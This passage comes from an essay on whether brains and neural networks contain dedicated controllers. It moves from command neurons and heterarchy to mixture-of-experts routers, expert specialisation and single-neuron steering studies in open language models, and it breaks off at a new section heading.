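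Verbruggen and his co-authors thought psychologists had carried out only half of the programme, because they had split the single executive into functions with names like "inhibition" and "updating" but often hadn't explained how any of them worked. In the stop-signal task, for example, people respond quickly to stimuli but must hold back when they hear a tone. Researchers estimate how long it takes to stop, and many, including Verbruggen's own group, had treated this estimate as the duration of an inhibition process. But it also includes the time it takes to notice the tone and select the stop response, so someone who is slow to notice the tone will appear to have weak inhibition.

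Verbruggen and colleagues propose three simpler steps: detecting a signal, selecting an action and carrying it out. During selection, evidence for each possible action builds up in a counter, and the first counter to reach its threshold determines the action. A counter needs no intelligence, so this step meets Dennett's condition. Their framework also includes task rules and a process that adjusts the steps after poor outcomes, and each of these needs a mechanism too.

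Even when a theorist supplies a mechanism, others may disagree about whether it removes the need for a controller. In 2020 James Schmidt, Baptist Liefooghe and Jan De Houwer presented PEP, a model that uses memories of earlier trials to explain how people switch between tasks, and claimed to have erased the homunculus. Longman (2020) accepted that PEP explains many of the known effects, but thought it would have difficulty explaining his own eye-tracking results, which active control explains easily. Monsell and McLaren (2020) objected instead, in *PEP Does Not Dispense with but Implements Task-Set Reconfiguration*, that the model contains the control process it was supposed to make unnecessary.

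Monsell and McLaren's point suggests that a theorist can get rid of a homunculus and keep a controller. A homunculus is a part whose workings the theory leaves unexplained. Once the theory supplies a mechanism, the part may still deserve to be called a controller.

van Gils, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *Rate-Coding Bundle Memory*, defend a dedicated control system on these grounds. They simulate how people keep track of the things mentioned in a conversation. Some simulated neurons stand for attributes, such as "black" or "cat", and a pool of memory neurons ties attributes into bundles. Four control neurons manage the pool. They signal that the input is new, that it matches an existing bundle, that it fits several bundles, or that the pool should go quiet. At each time step, the basic change in the firing rates is

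$$\Delta \mathbf{r} = \gamma W \mathbf{r}_t - d\,\mathbf{r}_t + \boldsymbol{\zeta}_t$$

where $\mathbf{r}_t$ lists the current rates, $W$ the connection strengths, $\gamma$ scales the incoming signals, $d$ is the rate of decay and $\boldsymbol{\zeta}_t$ is random noise, which is zero for most neurons. The model then keeps the rates within fixed limits. The neuron for new input follows this rule with slightly different parameters.

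Suppose the model receives an artificial sentence that means "there is a black cat". No memory neuron is yet tied to these attributes, so the neuron for new input becomes active and boosts the unassigned memory neurons. These inhibit one another until only one stays active, and its connections to "black" and "cat" strengthen. It also activates the control neuron for existing bundles, which takes over from the neuron for new input. At the end of the sentence, the suppression neuron quiets the memory neurons. When "cat" appears again, it reactivates the same memory neuron, which reactivates "black".

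The fourth control neuron delays the competition when a word is ambiguous. If the pool already holds a big cat and a big dog, the word "big" fits both, and without this neuron the competition would tend to settle on one of them arbitrarily. The delay lasts until another word distinguishes them.

Van Gils and colleagues had previously written the control system as a set of if-then rules, which they admit was open to the homunculus objection. The new version answers that objection because none of its neurons has to understand anything. However, the researchers chose the wiring, and words like "a" and the ends of sentences activate some control neurons directly, so part of the control comes from the input. The model shows how a brain could contain a dedicated control structure, but finding out whether real brains contain these four neurons would require brain recordings.

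### Neurons that seem to give orders

Biologists studying small animals could test for a controller more directly, because they could often find the same neuron in every individual. In 1964 Cornelis Wiersma and Kazuo Ikeda described nerve cells in the crayfish that "command" the swimmerets, the small paddles under its tail. Other biologists took up the term. Kupfermann and Weiss (1990), in *The Concept of the Concept of Command Neurons*, recall that people generally used it without reference to function, although the word clearly implied one. In *The Command Neuron Concept* (1978), they had proposed a test with three parts:

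- The neuron is active in a characteristic way when a stimulus normally triggers the behaviour.
- If researchers remove the neuron, the stimulus no longer triggers the behaviour (the neuron is necessary).
- If researchers make the neuron fire in its normal pattern, the complete behaviour occurs (the neuron is sufficient).

It is hard for a single neuron to be both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. If either of two neurons can trigger an escape, neither is necessary, and if the escape needs both at once, neither is sufficient. Kupfermann and Weiss therefore allowed for a "command system", a group of neurons that together pass the test. A neuron in the group is a "command element" if it produces part of the behaviour by itself, and a "modulatory element" if it only changes what the others produce.

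The lateral giant neurons of the crayfish came close to qualifying individually as controllers. In 1981 Glen Olson and Franklin Krasne reported that firing them causes a tail-flip escape and that silencing them prevents the escape that normally follows a sharp tap on the abdomen. In fish, one impulse in one Mauthner cell starts a fast escape turn, but when Robert Eaton and colleagues destroyed these cells in goldfish, the fish could still make fast escapes through other pathways.

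Fruit flies gave a similar result. Activating a fly's giant fibres makes it jump into the air, but *The functional organization of descending sensory-motor pathways in Drosophila* (2018) notes that the fly needs them only for its fastest kind of take-off. The paper adds that very few neurons in any animal meet the full test.

Neurons that can trigger a behaviour are much more common than neurons the behaviour requires. In *Optogenetic dissection of descending behavioral control in Drosophila* (2018), researchers used light to activate descending neurons, which carry signals from a fly's brain to the nerve cord that moves its body. Activation affected behaviour for 80 per cent of the cell types tested. Most of these types produced a stereotyped behaviour, but several types often produced the same one, and the effect often depended on what the fly had been doing beforehand.

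Larval zebrafish have neurons that can start a hunt when there is nothing to catch. *Pretectal neurons control hunting behaviour* (2019) reports that activating just one of these cells was sometimes enough to start a hunt, and that destroying such cells impaired normal hunting. The researchers called the group a command system, because in larger nervous systems other neurons can usually make up for the loss of a single neuron.

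A neuron described as "sufficient" for a behaviour may still depend on many other neurons. *Descending networks transform command signals into population motor control* (Braun, Hurtak and colleagues, 2024) examined fly neurons that earlier researchers thought could drive a behaviour alone, and found that they activate networks of other descending neurons. Neurons with many such partners need them to produce a complete behaviour, and produce only simple movements without them. The earlier experiments had left the partners in place, so they showed only that the neuron could start the behaviour in an intact fly.

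Biologists still disagree about how common command-like neurons are. According to the 2018 paper on descending pathways, large groups of neurons probably encode most instructions for movement jointly. A 2023 review, *Descending control of motor sequences in Drosophila*, finds more evidence for individual command-like neurons than for such group codes. One of its examples of a group code is a set of 15 similar neurons used in flight. Activating more of them makes the wings beat more widely. The balance of evidence may partly reflect the methods, since activating one cell type at a time is well suited to finding single cells with large effects. In the subtitle of her 1986 paper, *From command fibers to command systems to consensus*, Kien was already asking whether the labels were still useful.

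A neuron could pass Kupfermann and Weiss's test without deciding anything. If every escape signal had to travel through one cell, that cell would be both necessary and sufficient for the escape, even if it only relayed a decision that other neurons had made. The test identifies bottlenecks, but calling such a cell a "command" neuron also implies that the decision happens there.

### Organisation without a single commander

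Other researchers designed systems that behave sensibly with little or no central command. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch gave an early argument for them in 1945, in *A Heterarchy of Values Determined by the Topology of Nervous Nets*. Suppose an animal prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If one part of its brain ranked everything on a single scale of value $u$, the animal's choices would require

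$$u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A)$$

which is impossible. McCulloch showed that a net of six neurons, connected in a circle of inhibitions, could nevertheless make these choices. He called the arrangement a heterarchy, as opposed to a hierarchy, because no value in it is highest. Later he suggested that command in the brain passes to whichever part has the most important information at the time. Circular preferences show only that a single ranking isn't needed for choice. They leave open whether most of an animal's choices depend on one.

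Oliver Selfridge's Pandemonium (1959), a design for recognising patterns such as letters, keeps a decision-maker but gives it very little to do. Selfridge called its parts demons. One layer measures features of the image, such as the number of horizontal lines. In the next layer, each letter has its own demon, which adds up the features with weights and "shrieks" more loudly the better they fit. A decision demon then picks the loudest:

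$$s_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,d_j, \qquad \text{choice} = \arg\max_i s_i$$

Here $d_j$ is the strength of feature $j$, $w_{ij}$ its weight for letter $i$, and $s_i$ the loudness of that letter's demon. The decision demon makes the final choice, but it has no information about letters and only compares numbers. Even that comparison doesn't require a separate part. In van Gils and colleagues' model, the memory neurons select a winner by inhibiting each other until one remains active.

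Rodney Brooks applied similar ideas to robots. Designers at the time usually had a robot build a model of its surroundings, plan an action and then carry it out. In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1986), Brooks instead gave his robot several layers of behaviour, each connecting sensors to motors. The lowest avoided obstacles, the next made the robot wander, and the third sent it towards distant places. A higher layer could replace signals in a lower one, but the lower one kept running, so the robot still avoided obstacles if a higher layer failed.

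Herbert, a later robot from Brooks's laboratory, collected drink cans without the arm sending any instruction to the hand. The arm moved until the fingers were on either side of a can. The can then broke a beam of light between the fingers, which made the hand close. An observer could easily have concluded that the hand was following a command. Brooks's approach still involved a hierarchy, though, because the designer had fixed in advance which layers could override others.

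Eisenreich, Akaishi and Hayden (2017) apply this way of thinking to the human brain in *Control without Controllers*. They question the usual assumption that control belongs to separate, specialised modules, and compare the brain with insect colonies, which coordinate their work without a supervisor. Brooks's robots and the colonies show that such coordination is possible, but not how much of it happens in a particular brain.

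### The Donkey Kong transistor

Brain researchers rarely know the right answer in advance, so they can't easily check whether their methods would find a controller. Jonas and Kording tested the methods on a simulation of the MOS 6502 processor, which engineers already understand. The simulation included 3,510 transistors and ran three early video games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

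Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. That leaves at most 385 whose removal stopped some games but not others. For some of these, removal stopped only one game, so a researcher who didn't know the chip might conclude they had found a "Donkey Kong transistor".

Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistor does a small job, such as helping to add two binary digits, and is not specialised for any game. The game is a program that the processor reads from memory. Losing the transistor matters only if the program relies on that job while starting up, and another game might rely on it too. The transistor is necessary for starting Donkey Kong on this chip, but calling it a "Donkey Kong transistor" falsely implies that this is what it is for.

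Recording activity could be just as misleading. Jonas and Kording described five transistors whose activity varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none of them was directly involved in setting it. They also used a statistical method that infers influence from whether activity in one region helps to predict later activity in another. It correctly detected that the registers, which hold numbers, affect the accumulator, which collects results, but for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

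Jonas and Kording caution against generalising from processors to brains, which are far more parallel and can often compensate for damage. They also think lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, because three whole games use too many operations at once.

The 6502's instruction decoder has some claim to be in control, because it turns each instruction into signals that switch the registers and the arithmetic unit on and off. The lesion counts did not single it out, because a transistor whose loss stops every game could belong to the decoder or to an adder. A researcher who found the decoder would still need to read the program to know what the chip would do next, since each instruction determines which signals the decoder sends.

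## What would make part of a network a controller?

The 6502's instruction decoder switches other parts of the chip on and off. Whether this makes it a controller depends on how the word is defined. A thermostat is the simplest device that is clearly a controller.

Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20 degrees in a room at 17 degrees. The setting is the target, and a thermometer is the sensor. The thermostat subtracts the thermometer's reading from the target (the comparison) and turns the boiler on if the difference is above zero (the action). The room warms up and the reading rises, until the boiler goes off at 20 degrees. This route from the result of the action back to the sensor is the feedback. In symbols,

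$$e_t = T^{*} - T_t, \qquad \text{boiler}_t = \begin{cases} \text{on} & \text{if } e_t > 0 \\ \text{off} & \text{if } e_t \le 0 \end{cases}$$

where $T^{*}$ is the target, $T_t$ the reading at time $t$ and $e_t$ the difference.

A controller is a part that registers the state of a process, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference. It doesn't have to understand anything, so this definition doesn't bring back the homunculus. The definition excludes a timer that turns the boiler on at six every morning, because the timer does so whatever the temperature.

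Watching the two devices for an hour may not be enough to tell them apart, since both turn on the same boiler. Opening a window reveals the difference, because only the thermostat then runs the boiler for longer. A good thermostat keeps the temperature almost constant while the boiler's activity varies with the weather, so someone who compared recordings of the two might wrongly conclude that the boiler has no effect on the room. Removing the thermostat on a mild day could also mislead them, because nothing would change.

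In a transformer, feedback can reach a neuron only through the tokens the model generates. A neuron's output can't return to it within a single forward pass, but it can affect the next token, which becomes part of the input to the next pass. A neuron could therefore regulate the output language over many tokens. To show that one does, a researcher could insert a few English words into a Chinese reply and check that the neuron's activation changes, that this change pushes the text back towards Chinese, and that the text no longer recovers when the researcher holds the activation fixed.

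### Six roles that people call "control"

Writers often use "control" for parts that do much less than a thermostat does. Parts of a heating system illustrate six different roles, and intervening on a part would produce a different pattern of results for each role.

| Role | Example in a heating system | Results that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing cause | Sunlight through a window | Changing it shifts the outcome somewhat, and other causes keep their effects |
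| Bottleneck | The only pipe from the boiler to the radiators | Blocking it stops the behaviour whatever earlier parts do; pasting in its activity from another input brings that input's outcome with it |
| Gain-setter | A half-open radiator valve | Changing it makes the response to other inputs larger or smaller; it has no effect when there is no input |
| Switch | A lever with a summer and a winter position | Forcing its state selects one behaviour or another; disturbing the outcome leaves its state unchanged |
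| Shared workspace | A panel that shows readings from many sensors to the boiler, the pump and the alarm | Many parts can change its contents; replacing one item changes what many other parts do, in ways that fit the new item |
| Controller | The thermostat | Its activity changes to oppose a disturbance; holding its activity fixed prevents the recovery; a new target leads to a new stable outcome |

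Most components that have any effect are contributing causes. A gain-setter multiplies a signal from elsewhere. If the output is $g \times x$, raising the gain $g$ from 1 to 2 turns an input of 3 into 6 but leaves an input of 0 at 0. The gates in Llama 3's feed-forward blocks work this way. A gain of 0 turns the input off, so a gain-setter that only takes the values 0 and 1 is a switch.

A bottleneck and a switch are easy to confuse because a behaviour can depend completely on either. A neuron that passed the command neuron test could be either. They differ in how much detail passes through them. A bottleneck is like a pipe that carries everything reaching a set of radiators, whereas a switch is like a lever that contributes only which of its two positions it is in.

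A controller can also contain a switch. A thermostat is a controller because a sensor and a comparison operate its switch, the relay that turns on the boiler. Ablation cannot distinguish between a bottleneck, a switch and a controller, because removing any of them may stop the same behaviour. The disturbance test can, and it is practical for networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers can intervene on a network at any point and any time, as precisely as they like.

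### Causes that permit and causes that select

A vending machine with eight drinks needs both electricity and a button press to dispense lemonade, but the button press selects which drink comes out. The philosopher James Woodward calls this property, which the electricity mostly lacks, causal specificity. In *Causation in Biology*, Woodward (2009) connects it with David Lewis's notion of influence, in which many different changes to the cause lead to correspondingly different changes in the effect, and also with the ideal of a cause that has only one effect.

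The first of these senses can be measured in bits. Set the cause $C$ at random and ask how much its setting reveals about the outcome $E$:

$$I(C;E) = H(E) - H(E \mid C)$$

Here $H(E)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome, and $H(E \mid C)$ is the uncertainty that remains after learning the setting. Pressing one of the eight buttons at random makes eight drinks equally likely, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the button removes all of it, so the button's specificity is 3 bits. Plugging or unplugging the machine at random while holding down one button can produce only that button's drink or nothing, so the plug's specificity is 1 bit.

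Biologists make a similar distinction between instructive and permissive causes. A single protein can trigger the formation of an entire body part, yet they may say that it only "permits" the process. *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* (Calcott, 2017) uses formal measures of causation to explore Woodward's suggestion that specificity explains this distinction.

The neuron that Liu studied in Qwen3-4B is closer to the plug than to the buttons. Adding its write vector can change English text to Chinese, a choice between two outcomes, but the rest of the network has to supply what the text is about. Similarly, the neuron from the "say a capital" group affects whether the answer is a capital or a state, but its strength doesn't determine whether the capital is Austin or Boston.

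High specificity does not make something a controller, however. The buttons select among eight outcomes but monitor nothing. A thermostat is a controller even though it can only turn a boiler on or off, which is 1 bit at any moment. Showing that a component selects among many outputs is a substantial result, but it doesn't establish that there is feedback.

Woodward discusses two further properties of causes. Stability is whether a causal relationship still holds when background conditions change. It was low for the fly neurons whose effects depended on what the fly had just been doing, and it would be low for a "language neuron" that worked only on arithmetic prompts. Proportionality is whether the description of the cause matches the changes in the effect without irrelevant detail. If a direction in the stream determines the language, and any of fifty neurons can push the stream along it,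 naming one neuron as the cause is too specific.

### Control without a top level

In *Grounding cognition*, Bechtel and Bich (2021) distinguish two kinds of mechanism in living things. Production mechanisms do the organism's work, and control mechanisms act on the production mechanisms. A control mechanism measures something, evaluates the options against a norm, and selects what the production mechanism will do. The norm can be built into the control mechanism's structure, so it need not be written down.

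The bacterium *E. coli* is one of their examples. It swims by rotating its flagella. When all the motors turn anticlockwise it moves forward, and when one or more turn clockwise it tumbles and ends up facing a random direction. Receptors on its surface detect nutrients and poisons. They adapt to the recent level, so after a strong signal the next must be stronger still to have an effect. This lets the cell detect whether a concentration is rising. The bacterium tumbles less often while food is getting more plentiful. This arrangement has all the parts of a thermostat, with a rising concentration as the target and feedback from the water the bacterium swims into.

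Bechtel and Bich's definition of a controller is broader than one based on the thermostat. Their smallest example is an enzyme that works at a different rate when a certain molecule binds to it. They count this as a decision even if the enzyme's earlier activity had no effect on whether the molecule is present. The narrower definition suits claims about networks better, because readers tend to assume that a controller gets feedback on its results.

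Bechtel and Bich argue that several control mechanisms in an organism often act on the same production mechanism, with no higher controller governing them all. They use McCulloch's word "heterarchy" for this arrangement. They argue that organisms are rarely organised like a company in which everyone ultimately reports to one person. In *Organization needs organization*, Bich argues that a heterarchy can coordinate an organism's activities without any centralised organisation. In a related paper, Bechtel and Bich describe local controllers that combine the information they collect themselves with information from other control mechanisms.

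The daily clock of some cyanobacteria is a good test of what "central" means. Three proteins go through a roughly 24-hour chemical cycle, which raises the activity of about 170 genes through another protein. The clock keeps running in constant light, and darkness resets it. Other mechanisms also act on gene expression in response to nutrients and poisons, and although the clock resembles a central controller, Bechtel and Bich describe it as one component in a heterarchy.

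"Central" combines three separate claims: that there is only one such part, that it serves many tasks, and that it controls other parts. The clock serves many tasks, but it isn't the only controller of gene expression. The only water main in a block of flats serves every flat, but it doesn't control anything in them.

Suppose instead that a computer in the basement sets the target of every flat's thermostat. Lowering the computer's setting from 20 to 18 degrees makes every flat settle at 18, while turning down the thermostat in one flat has no effect on the computer. Making these changes is a way to test whether the computer controls the thermostats. If the computer also adjusts its settings to bring the building's fuel use towards a target, it is a central controller, meaning a single controller that governs many different tasks and components.

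Bechtel and Bich expect heterarchy in organisms because evolution adds new control mechanisms one at a time, wherever they help, much as a programmer patches old code without redesigning it. This argument doesn't apply directly to neural networks, since training can adjust all the weights together. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether a network has a top level.

### What a router does

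The router in a mixture-of-experts layer is a useful case because anyone can check its formula. The router multiplies the incoming vector $x$ by a matrix to get a score $s_i$ for each expert. It keeps the set $\mathcal{T}$ of the $k$ highest scores and turns them into weights, and the layer adds up the weighted outputs of the chosen experts:

$$g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{T}} e^{s_j}}, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} g_i\,E_i(x)$$

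Suppose there are four experts with scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the router keeps the top two. Since $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, the weights are 7.39/10.11 = 0.73 and 2.72/10.11 = 0.27. The other two experts don't run. (Some models compute the weights over all four experts before dropping two, which gives 0.64 and 0.24 unless they rescale the pair afterwards.)

Suppose the first expert is faulty and outputs only zeros. Its weight is still 0.73, because the router computed the scores from $x$ before any expert ran. The router has no sensor for the experts' outputs. In the table's terms, it is a switch with many positions, and also a gain-setter, because its weights scale those outputs. It comes closer to a control mechanism in Bechtel and Bich's sense, because it uses information to select experts, although they ground the norms of such mechanisms in an organism's need to maintain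 itself. The router could still get feedback through the generated text, as any component could, but the formula doesn't include such feedback, and someone would have to demonstrate it with a disturbance.

No single router controls the whole network either. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers, and each mixture-of-experts layer has its own 128 experts and its own router, which selects eight of those experts for each token. A router can't select experts in another layer. It affects later routers only by changing the residual stream they receive, as every other component does.

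Choosing 8 experts out of 128 allows about 1.4 trillion combinations, so a router could in principle be a very specific cause. But its choice follows from the incoming vector. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) prove that similar vectors must get similar scores, because the router is a linear map, and they confirm this in five models. They conclude that patterns in the choice of experts come from how the model arranges its representations, not from the router. At the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" went to many of the same experts in a text about daily life and in one about coding. The overlap was smaller in later layers, after attention had mixed in more of the context. Earlier layers therefore do much of the sorting that the name "router" suggests the router does itself.

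Mixture-of-experts models do involve something like a thermostat, but it belongs to the training process. Without intervention, a model in training may send nearly everything to a few experts. Engineers often prevent this with a penalty, which Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick simplify to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bal}} = \left\| \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{softmax}(P h_i) - \frac{1}{E}\mathbf{1} \right\|^2$$

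where $P$ is the router's matrix, $h_i$ is the vector for token $i$, $N$ is the number of tokens and $E$ is the number of experts. The sum measures each expert's average share of the routing, and $1/E$ is the target share. With four experts, the target is 0.25. If one of them has a share of 0.40, the penalty pushes the router's weights in a direction that lowers it, and the next batch of text shows whether the share has fallen. This loop has a target, a sensor, a comparison, an action and feedback. It regulates how evenly the experts work, not whether they are right, and it ends when training ends.

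### Do the experts specialise by subject?

*Mixtral of Experts* (2024) looked for subject specialists among the experts in Mixtral, an early open model of this kind, and found none. At every layer, the routers distributed text among the experts in very similar ways for physics and mathematics papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. Only a set of artificial mathematics problems differed slightly. The clearest patterns concerned the form of the text. In code, for example, the tokens for indentation always went to the same experts.

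*Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (2024) reported that a router with frozen weights distributed text much as a trained router did. The paper also suggested that experts specialise weakly by topic. But Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick think Mixtral may be an exception, because its experts probably started as copies of one ordinary feed-forward block.

Studies from 2026 find much specialisation, though rarely by school subject. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) used a language model to label hundreds of experts in three models, based on the texts where each expert added most to the stream. Many labels described narrow operations, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. To check the labels, they wrote new prompts for 30 experts in OLMoE. In most cases, the matching expert was among the eight that contributed most to the expected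 word. On prompts meant for other experts, it went unselected 80 per cent of the time.

OLMoE selects 8 of 64 experts, so an expert picked at random would be absent 87.5 per cent of the time. The second figure is therefore weaker than it sounds. The first is stronger evidence, since a given expert would be among the top eight by chance only about one time in eight. Herbst et al. call the test causal, but it calculates each expert's contribution without removing any expert.

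How often an expert is selected is also a poor guide to how much it contributes to a particular feature. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation into many features of which only a few are active at once, and calculated how much of each feature came from each expert in three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. At layer 30, the largest of the eight router weights averaged 0.23, but the largest single contribution to a feature averaged 0.51. They also found one expert mainly for Java and another for the code of web pages, which a count over "code" in general would have merged.

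In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) found that experts were only partly specialized by meaning. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted its selection and grouped them by meaning. A fully specialized expert's features would form one cluster, and random features would form about 16.6. The experts averaged 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. They argue that unrelated topics can share an expert because those topics rarely occur together and so seldom interfere. The penalty for dividing work unevenly among experts may add to the effect, because spreading a batch of training text that covers few subjects over all the experts splits each subject up.

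These results conflict less than they seem to, because Zhuo and colleagues examined what experts contribute, while Lasy and colleagues examined what gets them selected, and the two groups studied mostly different models. Zhuo and colleagues also illustrate the themes with word clouds, which make rare topics easy to miss.

Part of the disagreement may come from treating the expert as the unit, which is a problem of proportionality in Woodward's sense. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ranked individual neurons inside the experts of six models by how much they added to the stream, and took the top 6.25 per cent for each kind of text, including mathematics, medicine, code and Chinese. Two samples of the same kind shared 58 to 74 per cent of these neurons, compared with 15 to 24 per cent for samples of different kinds.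 The neurons specific to one kind of text were spread over experts that were also used for other kinds, but 13 to 23 per cent of the experts held most of them and received more tokens from that kind of text. These models therefore do specialise by subject, but the specialisation only loosely matches the boundaries between experts.

How much experts specialise by language or task depends on the model and its training. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) found that 56.2 per cent of the experts in a Qwen model had a measurable preference for Hebrew or English, compared with about a quarter in a Nemotron model. In the small models of *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026), ordinary training produced no clear match between tasks and experts. Adding a penalty during training produced a clear match with about the same accuracy, so a neat division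 of labour was possible in these models but not necessary for good performance.

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sorted the questions of a multiple-choice exam into nine subject areas and looked for experts that ranked near the top in more than 80 per cent of those areas. In all three models they tested, a small group of experts received most of the routing weight whatever the subject. They call this group a "standing committee" and take it as evidence of "a strong structural bias toward centralized computation".

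Some of the overlap may come from the multiple-choice format of the questions. By default, the committee study recorded the routers' weights at the last token of each question, and multiple-choice questions tend to end alike. Zhou and colleagues found that multiple-choice and free-form text on the same kind of content shared only about 35 per cent of their top neurons, while two samples in the same format shared more than 60 per cent. This objection is weaker for the general web text that the committee study also used. But Zhuo and colleagues found no small group of experts that dominated Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the study's three models. In each layer they examined, the ten experts with the most features accounted for at most 30 per cent of the links between experts and the features they dominate.

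Even if the committee is real, it meets only one of the three conditions for being central, which is serving many tasks. It has several members, and it cannot control the other experts in its layer. All the selected experts in a layer receive the same vector and work in parallel, and the layer then adds up their outputs, so no expert can affect what another in that layer does with the same token. The experts work on every subject but, unlike a human committee, don't make decisions that bind others.

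## Do single parts control what a model does?

Most claims of control are about parts smaller than an expert, such as one neuron in an ordinary feed-forward block. Liu's June 2026 preprint provides the strongest evidence that such a small part can change a whole model's behaviour.

### A dose that turns English into Chinese

Liu adds a multiple $t$ of a neuron's write vector $\mathbf{v}$ to the residual stream $\mathbf{r}$. Whether a given $t$ is large depends on how long the stream is at that layer, so Liu measures the dose against a budget $B$, the dose at which the added vector is as long as the stream itself:

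$$B = \frac{\|\mathbf{r}\|}{\|\mathbf{v}\|}, \qquad g = \frac{t}{B}$$

Later layers normalise the stream before they read it, which discards its length and keeps its direction. What counts is therefore how far the dose has turned the stream towards the write vector. Liu measures this by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 at right angles and 1 when they point the same way. Before any dose, most write vectors are almost at right angles to the stream. The stream and the added vector then form the two short sides of a right triangle, with lengths in the ratio 1 to $g$, and the new stream is the long side. This gives

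$$\cos\theta = \frac{g}{\sqrt{1+g^2}}$$

Suppose the stream has length 100 and the write vector has length 2, so the budget is 50. A dose of 17 gives $g = 0.34$ and a cosine of 0.32. The cosine rises to 0.71 at a dose of 50 and 0.84 at a dose of 77. Each further increase of the same size turns the stream less, and the cosine never reaches 1.

The trigger is the point on this scale where the behaviour changes, and the ceiling is the point where the text becomes repetitive or scrambled. Liu calls the range between them the control window. For the language neuron in Qwen3-4B, the trigger is at 0.32 and the ceiling at 0.84, so the control window in the example covers doses between 17 and 77.

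Inside the window, the model answered 12 of 12 English prompts in Chinese, starting with the first token. It did so even when the prompt told it to answer only in English. Liu also dosed ten random neurons from the same layer, matched for budget, and none of them changed the language, so a large disturbance alone doesn't explain the effect. The language neuron worked only with negative doses, so Liu was in effect subtracting its write vector.

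The cosine needed to trigger the switch to Chinese also depends on how much text the model has written. At a cosine of 0.20, the model took 96 tokens to switch on half the prompts, compared with one token at 0.28.

A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B has a similar effect on arithmetic. With the neuron dosed, the model completes "3+4=" by writing "3×4=12". The product never appeared within the first six tokens at any of 13 doses, and larger doses did not make it appear earlier. Dosing ten random neurons from the same layer left the model adding correctly. Since the model still works out the right product, Liu concludes that the neuron selects an operation and the rest of the network carries it out, a description that fits a switch rather than a controller.

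Liu then stopped the dose partway through the text. The arithmetic mostly went back to addition, but the Chinese continued in 83 to 100 per cent of cases. When Liu gave the model a Chinese opening and no dose, it also continued in Chinese, on 11 of 12 prompts. A few words of Chinese are therefore enough to keep the model writing Chinese, whether or not the neuron is dosed, which rules out the explanation that the neuron had latched on like a switch. If the neuron counts as controlling the output language, so does the preceding text.

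### How far the single-neuron results go

Liu's main rule is that a neuron gives coherent control if its trigger lies below its ceiling. Liu concedes that this is close to a definition. It is an empirical claim only if someone can predict the trigger and the ceiling before giving the dose.

The dose at which text collapses is fairly predictable. Liu dosed 24 random neurons in each of six models. In the five Qwen and Llama models, the text collapsed at an average of 1.37 to 1.65 times the budget. In Gemma-3-4B, it collapsed at 0.31 times the budget. That is a cosine of about 0.30, slightly below the level at which Qwen's language neuron takes effect. Almost all the length of Gemma's stream lies in a single dimension, so a modest addition in another direction outweighs everything else in the stream.

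The trigger has no comparable theory, so Liu could only estimate it from the kind of behaviour involved. Liu wrote down forecasts for 15 neurons before dosing them. Liu correctly forecast whether a neuron would have a working window in 11 of the 15 cases, but always guessing "yes" would have been right in 10. The predicted ceilings were off by an average of 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, which Liu treats as the real result. All 15 neurons were connected with refusing requests, so the forecasts were never tested on neurons connected with language or arithmetic.

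The rule is also hard to refute. Liu decided in advance that a neuron with no response at any coherent dose would count as a separate category rather than a failure, and classed all four misses as consistent with the rule. Deciding this beforehand is better than afterwards, but a neuron that does nothing should still count as evidence against a theory that identified it as controlling behaviour.

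Not every behaviour has such a neuron. Liu looked for one that would turn a prose answer into JSON, a structured data format, and found none among 1,200 neurons. A quicker screen scored another 57,344 neurons by how much they favoured an opening bracket as the first token. The best candidate produced valid JSON on one prompt in four. A scan of 1,200 neurons also found none that would reverse the direction of a sort.

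Researchers often rank neurons by a gradient, which estimates how much the output would change after a tiny change to the neuron. By this measure, the language neuron ranked in the bottom few per cent, and the arithmetic neuron ranked last in a pool of 61. Liu argues that gradients miss the true controllers, but these rankings support a more modest reading. A gradient describes a neuron's effect near its usual activation, and the dose that switches the language is a third as long as the entire stream. The neuron could have a low gradient and still switch the language if it had almost no influence on language in ordinary use and a great deal when pushed far outside its usual range. Ablating the neuron while the model writes Chinese without a dose would help to settle this, though a null result could also mean that other parts had compensated.

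Liu is the preprint's only author and works at Palo Alto Networks, a security company. No independent team appears to have published a replication. The closest support comes from more general work on language steering. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for steering methods, describes a 2025 study in which Chou and colleagues changed one feature from a sparse autoencoder and got the intended language up to 90 per cent of the time. This makes it more believable that a single direction can select the language. It is weaker evidence about single neurons, because a feature is a direction that many neurons can contribute to.

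Researchers who work with neurons have mostly used sets of them. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) steers the output language by activating groups of language-specific neurons, and notes in its conclusion that languages may be spread over larger sub-networks that a search for isolated neurons would miss. The author of an unreviewed project page, *Core story*, reproduced a classifier that detects made-up answers from neuron activations, but the importance of the top neuron did not hold up. With one setting, the signal was spread over 219 neurons, which the page describes as "not a single control node".

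### A weight that every task needs

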